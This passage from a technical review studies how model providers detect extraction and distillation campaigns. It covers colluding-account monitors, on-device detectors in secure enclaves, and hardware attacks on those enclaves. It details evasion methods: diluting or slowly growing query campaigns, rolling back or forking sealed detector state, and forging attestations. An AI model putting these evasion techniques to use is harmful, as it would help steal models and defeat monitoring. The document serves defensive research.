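| Real users' prompts, chosen to include more maths | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts, chosen at random | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hollowed selection was the only version that caught diluted campaigns. It caught 50% to 57% of them in three runs with different campaign queries, and 89% with another sentence encoder. It caught 96% when it examined all of a week's active accounts instead of a sample. In the earlier weeks, detectors that judged accounts one at a time had caught at most 1% of the undiluted maths campaigns.

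Khilar also tried the MMD test that Liu, Guo and Dong developed for text. On the earlier weeks, it caught 60% of the undiluted maths campaigns, but its false alarm rate was 11.6%, compared with 0.3% in its original evaluation. Liu, Guo and Dong took the reference queries and the benign test queries from the same collection, whereas the subjects that real users ask about change from week to week. On the same weeks, the two-scale test caught 93% of the maths campaigns with a false alarm rate of 0.7%.

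Detection also depended on the campaign's subject. In that comparison, the two-scale test caught 62% of campaigns that sent coding problems but only 1% of those that used Alpaca, a dataset of varied everyday instructions. An attacker who wants general ability rather than one skill may therefore escape detection without disguising any queries. The detection rates on the untouched weeks are all for maths campaigns, so they don't show whether hollowed selection does better on broad ones.

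Detectors also tend to miss campaigns that grow slowly. When a maths campaign built up over the eight weeks before the test, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection, from 80% to 2% for the two-scale test, and from 89% to zero for multi-outlier selection. Liu, Guo and Dong had found a similar problem when attacks contaminated their reference traffic. A long history doesn't dilute the contamination enough. The threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so once more than 1% of the history contains the campaign, its own scores can set the threshold. In the earlier weeks, keeping an old reference that the campaign hadn't reached raised the two-scale test's detection rate from 12% to 44%, but the false alarm rate reached 5.2%.

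### Fifty accounts among thousands

The colluding accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in most of these tests. Among 100,000 active accounts, the same 50 would be only 0.05%. WildChat doesn't have that many users in a week, so Khilar built larger populations by combining accounts from different weeks of the year. The campaign stayed the same size:

| Accounts | Colluding share | Two-scale test detects the campaign | True colluding group scores above the threshold |
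|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows what would happen if the monitor were given the right accounts to score. The campaign was still distinctive enough to set off the alarm, but the monitor selected the wrong accounts. Hollowed selection failed even more abruptly, catching every undiluted campaign among 1,000 accounts and none among 2,500, because honest groups with a stronger shared direction displaced the colluding one.

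Multi-outlier selection largely solved this problem by examining several groups, and found 93% to 100% of undiluted campaigns in populations of up to 10,000. But Khilar set the thresholds for all these figures using the test traffic, which a provider can't do. With a threshold set in advance, multi-outlier selection had a false alarm rate of at least 5% in large populations, against a target of 1%. At the 5% setting, it caught 53% to 100% of undiluted campaigns but only 3% to 10% of diluted ones.

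Khilar found no detector that was accurate enough and raised few enough false alarms when the colluding share was 2.5% or lower. Detection may be even harder in practice, because these tests combine accounts from different weeks. This breaks up honest groups that were active at the same time, such as students with a shared deadline, and makes the campaign easier to detect.

### Benchmarks that set off the alarm

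The monitor responds to a group that concentrates on a subject other users seldom raise, whatever the group's purpose. In one comparison, it caught campaigns of maths questions written by people 94% of the time and campaigns of generated questions 79% of the time. This contradicted the belief on which Khilar based the two-scale score, that machine-generated questions would stand out because they cover a subject without repeating themselves.

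The two-scale test also flagged honest users who were evaluating a model. Khilar simulated benign groups that ran GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, from three or ten accounts. These groups triggered the test in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as an extraction campaign did. Groups that ran MMLU, which covers many subjects, triggered it in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

Hollowed selection didn't solve this problem. On the untouched weeks, it flagged 34% of the GSM8K runs that used three accounts and all of those that used ten. A provider could perhaps recognise the best-known benchmarks and let them through, but an attacker could then send the same questions. It is more practical to use an alarm to choose which accounts a human reviewer examines.

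It is harder to say how often the monitor flags other honest groups. During development, hollowed selection raised no false alarm in 960 windows. If the windows were independent, that would put the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But they were sampled from only 24 weeks, 40 from each, and windows from the same week share users and news. Treating the weeks as the independent units raises the upper limit to about 12%, or a false alarm every eight or nine weeks. This caution proved justified on the 17 untouched weeks, where the false alarm rate for the three versions was nearly twice the 1% target and the alarms came from only two or three weeks.

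Honest traffic had also changed. Khilar measured how strongly accounts shared a direction relative to the same queries shuffled at random between accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the earlier weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. A provider can't assume that such figures from a public chat log apply to its own customers, particularly businesses that run automated jobs from many accounts.

### What stealth costs the attacker

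A campaign that escapes detection isn't necessarily worth running. Khilar therefore trained a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested it on 400 GSM8K problems. Before training, it solved 3.5% of them. With 3,000 queries, it improved as follows:

| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
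| Maths problems from the dataset | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half maths problems, half ordinary prompts | 7.6 | 73% |
| Maths problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | 42% |
| Real users' prompts, chosen to include more maths | 2.2 | 21% |

The campaigns in the last two rows evaded every detector, but no campaign that did so kept more than 42% of the full gain. Diluting a campaign with ordinary prompts reduced the gain less. Those prompts didn't improve the student's maths, so a half-diluted campaign was about as useful as an undiluted one of half the size. The attacker could make up the loss by sending more queries, although hollowed selection would still have caught many of these campaigns.

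The stealthiest attackers ran short of suitable prompts. Real users in the log asked few maths questions, and many of those were of little use for GSM8K. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrote maths problems in the style of users' messages, but a classifier still distinguished the rewrites from real messages with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98, and only 7.9% passed as real. To get past the detectors, the campaign had to reuse the most convincing rewrites so heavily that its prompts were equivalent to only about 151 different ones.

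These results give some reason for optimism, but they come from one very small student, one benchmark and two training runs. A gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400. The answers came from existing datasets and logs rather than a live model under attack. The model that rewrote the problems was far weaker than those available in 2026 to a well-funded attacker, who could probably produce more convincing messages. A relay wouldn't need such messages, because its customers write the prompts.

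Hiding the queries also did not hold back a student that already had most of the skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions and no more from 900, apparently because it only had to learn how to present its answers. Replacing half of the questions with ordinary prompts made no measurable difference. Companies that distil frontier models already have capable models of their own, so some of their campaigns may also need few queries and lose little by hiding them.

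The monitor evaluates a whole week of queries at a time, so even a campaign caught at the first opportunity has already received about 1,640 answers. Khilar estimates that these answers improved SmolLM2-360M by 8.8 points if the campaign was undiluted and 5.6 if it was half diluted.

Stealthy campaigns could still be partly distinguished from honest traffic. Hollowed selection usually scored the campaign of real users' prompts with extra maths higher than honest traffic (AUC 0.97), but rarely high enough to set off the alarm. A sequential test that combined evidence over several weeks might catch this campaign. However, the difference in scores was partly due to how Khilar built the campaigns. Each colluding account sent prompts drawn from many users, which made it less focused than a real person's account. Even when the prompts were chosen at random, the AUC was 0.88.

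### Combining queries with other evidence

Queries are much more useful for detecting a campaign once the provider knows some of its accounts. Khilar assumed that payment or network data had already exposed 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts (30%), and added the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar to those of the known accounts. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where hollowed selection had found almost nothing by itself. The known accounts help the monitor select the right group, which was the hard part in large populations.

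The test made this easier than it would be in practice, since it assumed the provider knew how many accounts were colluding and again used thresholds set with the test traffic. The method would also flag honest users. Only 35 colluding accounts remained to be found, so if all 50 additions were new, at least 15 were innocent. A provider would have to check each flagged account before suspending it.

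A provider can also create new evidence by intervening. Khilar simulated a provider that slowed down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watched whether the group's work moved to other accounts. Because the provider picks the weeks at random, it can use the schedule to calculate how likely a coincidence is, without relying on past traffic that an attacker may have contaminated. When about half of the colluding accounts were in the slowed group, the test detected every campaign that moved work to the other colluding accounts.

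The test took twelve weeks, though, and it slowed any honest accounts in the group. In 82% to 98% of runs, it also flagged an honest team that shared a queue of work and switched accounts when one became slow.

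## Can the detector run on the user's device without contacting a server?

A monitor that compares accounts has to receive everyone's queries, but some services put the model on the customer's own phone or computer so that no query leaves the device. This protects private data, which is essential if the law forbids the customer to send it to an outside company. *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) adds that a local model answers faster, works offline and reduces the provider's server costs.

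The owner of the device may be the attacker. If the weights are in an ordinary file, the owner can copy it without sending any probing queries. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, cites a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. If the detector is ordinary software, the owner can also edit the program to skip the check.

### How MLCapsule works

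MLCapsule, the system that Hanzlik and colleagues proposed, puts the model and the detector in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of the processor that the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The prototype uses Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and works as follows:

1. The customer downloads the enclave's program and can read its code to check that it never sends their data to the provider. Once started, the enclave creates a public key for encryption and a private key that stays inside.
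2. The processor signs a report that identifies the program and contains the public key. This is remote attestation. The signature shows the provider that a genuine processor is running exactly this program in isolation.
3. The provider checks the signature, encrypts the model's weights with the public key and sends them. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave "seals" the weights, which means that it encrypts them again with a key derived from a secret in the chip and the program's identity. The customer's disk stores the sealed file. The same program on the same processor can derive the key again, but no other program or machine can. From now on, the device needs no contact with the provider.
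5. For each query, an ordinary application passes the input and the sealed file to the enclave. The enclave runs the detector on the input and refuses if it looks suspicious. Otherwise, it unseals the weights layer by layer, computes the answer and releases only that.
6. The enclave updates its records, such as a count of queries, and seals them for next time.

The device's owner can't skip the detector, because the only program that can decrypt the weights also runs the check. The query count lets the provider charge for use. The provider sets a query allowance during setup, and the enclave stops answering when the count reaches that limit.

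### The security claim

Hanzlik and colleagues prove that a client learns no more from MLCapsule than from a server that runs the same model. They define this through a game in which a hidden coin toss decides whether an attacker interacts with the real enclave and encrypted weights or with a simulator. The simulator has no access to the weights and can only send inputs to the model and pass on the answers. The system is secure if no efficient attacker can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing. Any attack on the enclave would then work equally well against the simulator, and therefore against a server.

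The proof replaces the real system with the simulator one piece at a time:

- The attacker can't forge an attestation, so the public key must come from a genuine enclave and the attacker doesn't have the private key.
- Without the private key, the attacker can't distinguish the encrypted weights from an encrypted zero, so the proof swaps one for the other.
- After the swap, the attacker holds nothing that depends on the weights except the model's answers.

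The theorem doesn't make extraction by queries harder. An attacker who can copy a logistic regression on a server with 41 queries can do the same in an enclave, so MLCapsule also needs a detector. The proof also doesn't cover side channels, such as the time a computation takes, and it assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the enclave's stored state.

MLCapsule's basic design treats the network's architecture as public and hides only the weights. The kennen-io attack, which the detector recognises, mostly infers architecture. The detector would therefore protect details such as the training algorithm, but it could protect the architecture only if the provider also encrypted the enclave's code. Hanzlik and colleagues say this is possible with existing tools.

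### What the checks cost

Hanzlik and colleagues measured running times on a desktop PC with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor. VGG-16 and MobileNet are two standard photo classifiers, included for comparison.

| Task | Time in the enclave | Time outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a photo with VGG-16 | 1,145 ms | 736 ms |
| Classify a photo with MobileNet | 427 ms | 197 ms |
| Single-query detector, one digit | 0.832 ms | – |
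| PRADA, digits (28 × 28 pixels) | 35 ms | 2.6 ms |
| PRADA, small colour photos (32 × 32) | 38 ms | 10.1 ms |
| PRADA, road signs (215 × 215) | 2,200 ms | 440 ms |

The single-query detector adds almost no delay. PRADA, which measures how far each query is from earlier ones, is still fast on small images, but it takes longer to check a large image of a road sign than VGG-16 takes to classify a photo.

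The PRADA figures assume 3,000 stored queries, which an honest client would accumulate after making about 5,000 queries. A colour image of 215 × 215 pixels contains 138,675 values, so at one byte per value, 3,000 images fill about 416 MB, but an application could use only 90 MB under SGX on that machine. Storing 3,000 images of digits takes about 2.4 MB. Hanzlik and colleagues timed a comparison with every stored query, so PRADA might run faster if it compared each query only with earlier ones of the same class, as Juuti and colleagues' version does.

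VarDetect and HODA store much less, but HODA runs every query through several saved copies of the protected model. Running five copies, each the size of VGG-16, would take almost six seconds per photo at the enclave's speed.

Small enclaves also limit which models a provider can protect. *Amulet* (2025) notes that most designs load only part of the model into the enclave at a time, and that some leave whole layers unprotected outside it. The device's owner could read those layers directly, and no detector of probing queries would detect this.

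### Memory that the owner can rewind

Any sequence detector on a customer's device, even one that stores only a single number, is also vulnerable to a rollback attack, in which the customer replaces the detector's records with an older copy. The enclave keeps these records in a sealed file on the customer's disk. Sealing prevents the customer from reading or editing the file, but not from replacing it.

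Suppose a detector needs 100 queries before it can raise an alarm. The attacker saves a copy of the sealed file right after setup, sends 99 queries, restores the copy and starts again. After about 100 rounds, the attacker has nearly 10,000 answers, but the detector's record has never held more than 99 queries. That is more answers than the MixMatch attacker needed to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. Restoring the copy also resets the query allowance, so the attacker doesn't have to pay for the extra answers.

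Kisand and Randmets (2025) explain in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* that the owner can also fork the enclave by starting several instances from the same file. If the queries are split evenly among ten instances, each detector receives only a tenth of them, much as if the attacker had ten colluding accounts on one machine.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which can only go up. The enclave advances the counter whenever it saves its records, writes the new value into the sealed file and later rejects any file with an older value. The counter must be stored where the device's owner can't reset it. Many computers have a suitable security chip, but Kisand and Randmets warn that each read or write takes hundreds of milliseconds and that frequent use might wear out the chip within days. Keeping the counter on a trusted outside server avoids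 the wear but requires a connection.

Intel once offered counters and a trusted clock with SGX, partly to enforce rules on offline devices. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, last reviewed in 2021, the company had removed both from its Linux software, including on client machines, but still supported the counters on Windows 10.

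A single-query detector will refuse the same image again after a rollback, but rollback still makes evasion easier. An attacker can try thousands of variations until one gets through, and nobody sees the refusals. A server could suspend an account after a few dozen refusals, but on the device, the attacker can erase the count by restoring an old file.

### SODA's local detector

Atrey and colleagues designed SODA for models that run on the user's device. It defends against attackers who want particular information from a model rather than a full copy. In one example, a bank's app runs a model that chooses credit card offers, and the attacker wants to learn which offers exist and who gets them. Such attacks take few queries. In a test on smartphone sensor data, 100 random inputs revealed all six activities that a neural network could recognise, such as walking and sitting.

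Like VarDetect, SODA compresses each query to a short code with an autoencoder, in this case one trained on normal inputs. The protected model works from the same code. After each query, SODA updates three measures:

- **r**, the running total of reconstruction errors, which grows quickly when the inputs are random.
- **d**, the running total of typical distances, where each new query adds its median distance from the user's earlier ones. It stays low when someone keeps making small changes to one input.
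- **o**, the entropy of the answers so far. It is zero if all the answers are the same and highest if every possible answer is equally common.

SODA rescales the measures and combines them with equal weights:

leakage = 0.33·r + 0.33·d + 0.33·o

The detector flags the user if this value is more than 20% above or below the value for training data after the same number of queries. It checks for both because some attackers explore widely while others stay close to one input.

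The paper's headline result is 89% accuracy in under 50 queries, but the test contained far more attackers than honest users. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply these counts when the protected model was a neural network:

| Test data | Detector | Attackers flagged | Honest users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone sensors | SODA | 94 of 100 | 9 of 30 |
| Smartphone sensors | PRADA | 100 of 100 | 28 of 30 |
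| Handwritten digits | SODA | 82 of 100 | 0 of 175 |
| Handwritten digits | PRADA | 100 of 100 | 175 of 175 |

On the sensor data, SODA flagged 30% of honest users. A detector that flagged everyone would have been 77% accurate in that test. If only 1% of users were attackers, SODA's accuracy would be about 70%. SODA did much better on the digit data, where it flagged none of the 175 honest users, although that result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.7%. PRADA did poorly partly because the test stopped at 50 queries, while Juuti and colleagues designed it to wait for more than 100 distances.

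SODA runs on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, where it increased the neural network's response time from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds and the application's size from 37 to 59 MB. The protected model's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 92.9% because it had to work from the compressed input. The detector can check the previous query in the background while the model answers the current one, so it doesn't have to delay answers.

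SODA encrypts the model and its records on disk, but decrypts them in ordinary memory rather than in an enclave, and assumes that the attacker can't inspect that memory. The encryption may stop a curious customer, but an expert with full control of the device could read the weights while the program runs.

SODA also isn't fully offline as designed. It regularly uploads its records to the provider so that an attacker can't reset it by deleting files or reinstalling the app. Atrey and colleagues consider this private because the records contain codes rather than raw queries, but the provider trained the autoencoder, including the decoder that turns codes back into inputs, so it could presumably reconstruct roughly what the user sent. For devices that never connect, they suggest user authentication and a monitor that blocks the user if files disappear. The monitor would catch a deleted file,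 but an attacker could replace the current file with an older genuine copy, which would still pass the encryption's integrity check.

### Can the provider expel an attacker?

Hanzlik and colleagues argue that local detection makes attackers easier to punish. They say an enclave is "tied to a particular person", so the provider can identify and expel a customer who sent malicious queries. They add that setting up a new enclave takes some effort.

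The hardware alone doesn't identify the customer. MLCapsule's attestation uses Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), an anonymous group signature that proves a genuine processor signed the report without revealing which one. The provider therefore has to get the customer's identity from an account or a payment at setup. An expelled customer could open another account on the same computer, and restoring an old sealed file would be even easier.

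The provider also has to find out that an attack happened. The enclave can refuse queries by itself, but it can report an attack only through the network connection of the device's owner, who can switch it off. An attacker who already has enough answers has no reason to reconnect.

MLCapsule's query allowance could give an offline detector occasional contact with the provider. When a customer requests more queries, the enclave could attach a signed count of refusals, and the provider could decline to renew the allowance. The provider would learn that something looked suspicious but not what the customer had asked. If each allowance covered 1,000 queries, a Knockoff attacker who needed 30,000 answers would need 30 allowances, provided that they couldn't roll back the query counter. Refusing renewal therefore works only against attackers who still need more queries.

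Hanzlik and colleagues also describe a stricter version in which the customer sends a hash of each query and needs the provider's signature before the enclave answers. This lets the provider count queries and see when they arrive, but the service no longer works offline. The provider could also test whether a customer had sent a particular file by hashing that file and comparing the hashes.

### Other devices, updates and appeals

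A local detector can monitor only the queries made on its own device. An attacker who buys ten copies of an app can divide the queries among them, and none of the ten detectors can compare its traffic with the others'. The provider might notice that someone used one payment card to set up ten enclaves, but it never receives the queries that would confirm the suspicion.

Detector updates are also slower on the device. A provider can change a detector on its server for every customer at once, while an offline device keeps the version it was set up with. The provider could make the enclave expire after a certain date or number of queries, but a date requires a trusted clock and a query limit requires a counter that the owner can't rewind. The owner might also keep using the old program and its sealed weights after an update.

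Honest users can't appeal a refusal while they are offline. For example, a clinic's camera might produce unusual retina scans that the detector keeps refusing. The provider has never seen the scans, so the clinic would have to send it some patient data for review, which local operation was meant to avoid. Even if the appeal succeeded, the correction would still have to reach the device. Unlike a server's customers, however, the clinic can read the enclave's code and find out that a detector is causing the refusals.

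### Enclaves on computers in 2025 and 2026

Intel dropped SGX from its consumer chips, although Hanzlik and colleagues had expected every PC with an Intel processor to have it eventually. The 9th and 10th generations of Intel's Core processors were the last to support it, according to TechSpot's *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security*.

Intel also shut down its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025. A provider that relied on this service, as MLCapsule's design does, can no longer verify a new customer's enclave, so it cannot safely send the weights. Intel's newer attestation method supports SGX on server processors, which a hospital could install in its own building.

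Enclaves have also turned out to be less secure than the theorem assumes. Hanzlik and colleagues warned against using the generation of SGX that their prototype uses, because of a "devastating" attack published in 2018. Kisand and Randmets describe more than a dozen other attacks, which exploit clues such as timing, memory access and power consumption, or lower the processor's voltage to make it miscalculate. In one, researchers recovered encryption keys from an enclave within 26 hours by reading the processor's own power meter. Intel has fixed many such flaws with updates, and the provider can use attestation to check whether a machine had these updates at setup. But if researchers publish a new flaw after setup, an attacker can choose not to install the fix.

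Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, are harder to fix. Both use a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots to exploit the way current server processors encrypt memory. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that a proper fix requires hardware changes and considers it unrealistic to wait for them. The consumer version of SGX encrypted memory differently and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because it doesn't promise protection against physical attacks.

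Cloud companies can reduce this risk by locking the server room, and Sakurai proposes certificates that prove which organisation manages a machine. Neither measure helps when the customer is the suspected attacker, because the customer owns the machine.

These attacks can undermine MLCapsule during setup. On Intel processors, they can reveal the key that signs attestations, which lets an attacker forge one. The provider would then encrypt the weights with a public key whose matching private key the attacker holds, and the attacker would have the whole model without sending any queries. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that issued fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its revocation lists, but these protect only providers who download the current version, and only before they deliver the model.

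One compromised device may be enough to harm everyone who uses the same model. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) points out that an attacker can use what they learn from that device to fool the model on others. Research on protecting local models often doesn't consider such compromises. *MirageNet* (2026), for example, assumes that the enclave is perfectly secure.

### Phones

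Phones have had enclaves for years, but app developers can seldom run models in them. Most Android phones have a protected area called TrustZone. Farina, Della Corte and colleagues report in *AnBridge* that manufacturers are reluctant to open it to outside developers, whose mistakes could endanger everything else in it. Developers mainly get key storage. *KeyDroid* (2025) describes Android's Keystore, which has let apps keep encryption keys in trusted hardware since 2011. An app could store a model's decryption key there, but it would still have to decrypt the model into ordinary memory to run it.

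The closest match to MLCapsule is Android's protected virtual machine, which Google introduced with Android 13 in 2022. It is a small, separate operating system with its own sealing key and attestation. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*, its contents stay confidential even if the main Android system is compromised. Not every phone has this optional feature, but Google says manufacturers will have to use equally strong isolation for various security tasks in future.

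Farina and colleagues built a tool that makes it easier to move AI code into these protected machines and tested it on a Google Pixel 7 Pro. Calls from the protected code to ordinary app functions took 2% to 14% longer. Their threat model covers malicious software on the phone but excludes side channels and extraction through queries, so a provider would still have to add a detector. The main system controls when the protected machine starts and stops, so a sequence detector would need a counter that the owner can't rewind.

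Attackers can also break into some phone enclaves by loading old programs with known flaws. Busch, Mao and Payer (2024), in *Spill the TeA*, collected 35,541 trusted programs from 1,330 versions of phone software by the five most common manufacturers. They found severe gaps in the protections against this attack, and used it to break into two kinds of enclave on fully updated devices. A later Chaos Computer Club talk, *Not To Be Trusted*, still describes the problem as widespread. If a phone accepts old programs, an attacker could also replace an improved detector with an older version.

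### Which detectors can work offline?

Single-query detectors can run fully offline. They store no query history that the device's owner could roll back, and the MLCapsule detector takes less than a millisecond per image. Classifiers that look for photographs from the wrong domain would also work, though a 101-layer network like the one Atli and colleagues used would take far longer. The device only needs to contact the provider to update the detector or handle an appeal. If the enclave is secure, the owner can't skip the check, but can still search for inputs that pass it.

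Sequence detectors such as PRADA, VarDetect, HODA and SODA can make their decisions offline, but they need either a trustworthy local counter or occasional contact with the provider. The enclave should contact the provider each time it starts from a sealed file, to confirm that the file is the latest one and that no other instance is running. If it checked in only after every 1,000 queries, an attacker could send 999, restore the old file and never check in. After the startup check, the enclave could work offline until the owner closes it or it reaches a fixed number of queries. If a session ended without a report, the provider could count its full allowance as used. The enclave would send only a short code for the file and a query count, so the user's inputs could stay on the device.

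The MMD detector for text would need more contact than that, because the provider has to keep its pool of benign traffic up to date. Storing this pool on every device would also give other people some customers' data in encoded form.

Detectors of colluding accounts can't work offline because they have to compare queries from different devices. A provider could ask each device to upload a summary of its queries, such as the fingerprint of subjects that Khilar's monitor uses. But the summary would reveal what each customer asks about, and an attacker's devices could stay offline until they had collected enough answers.
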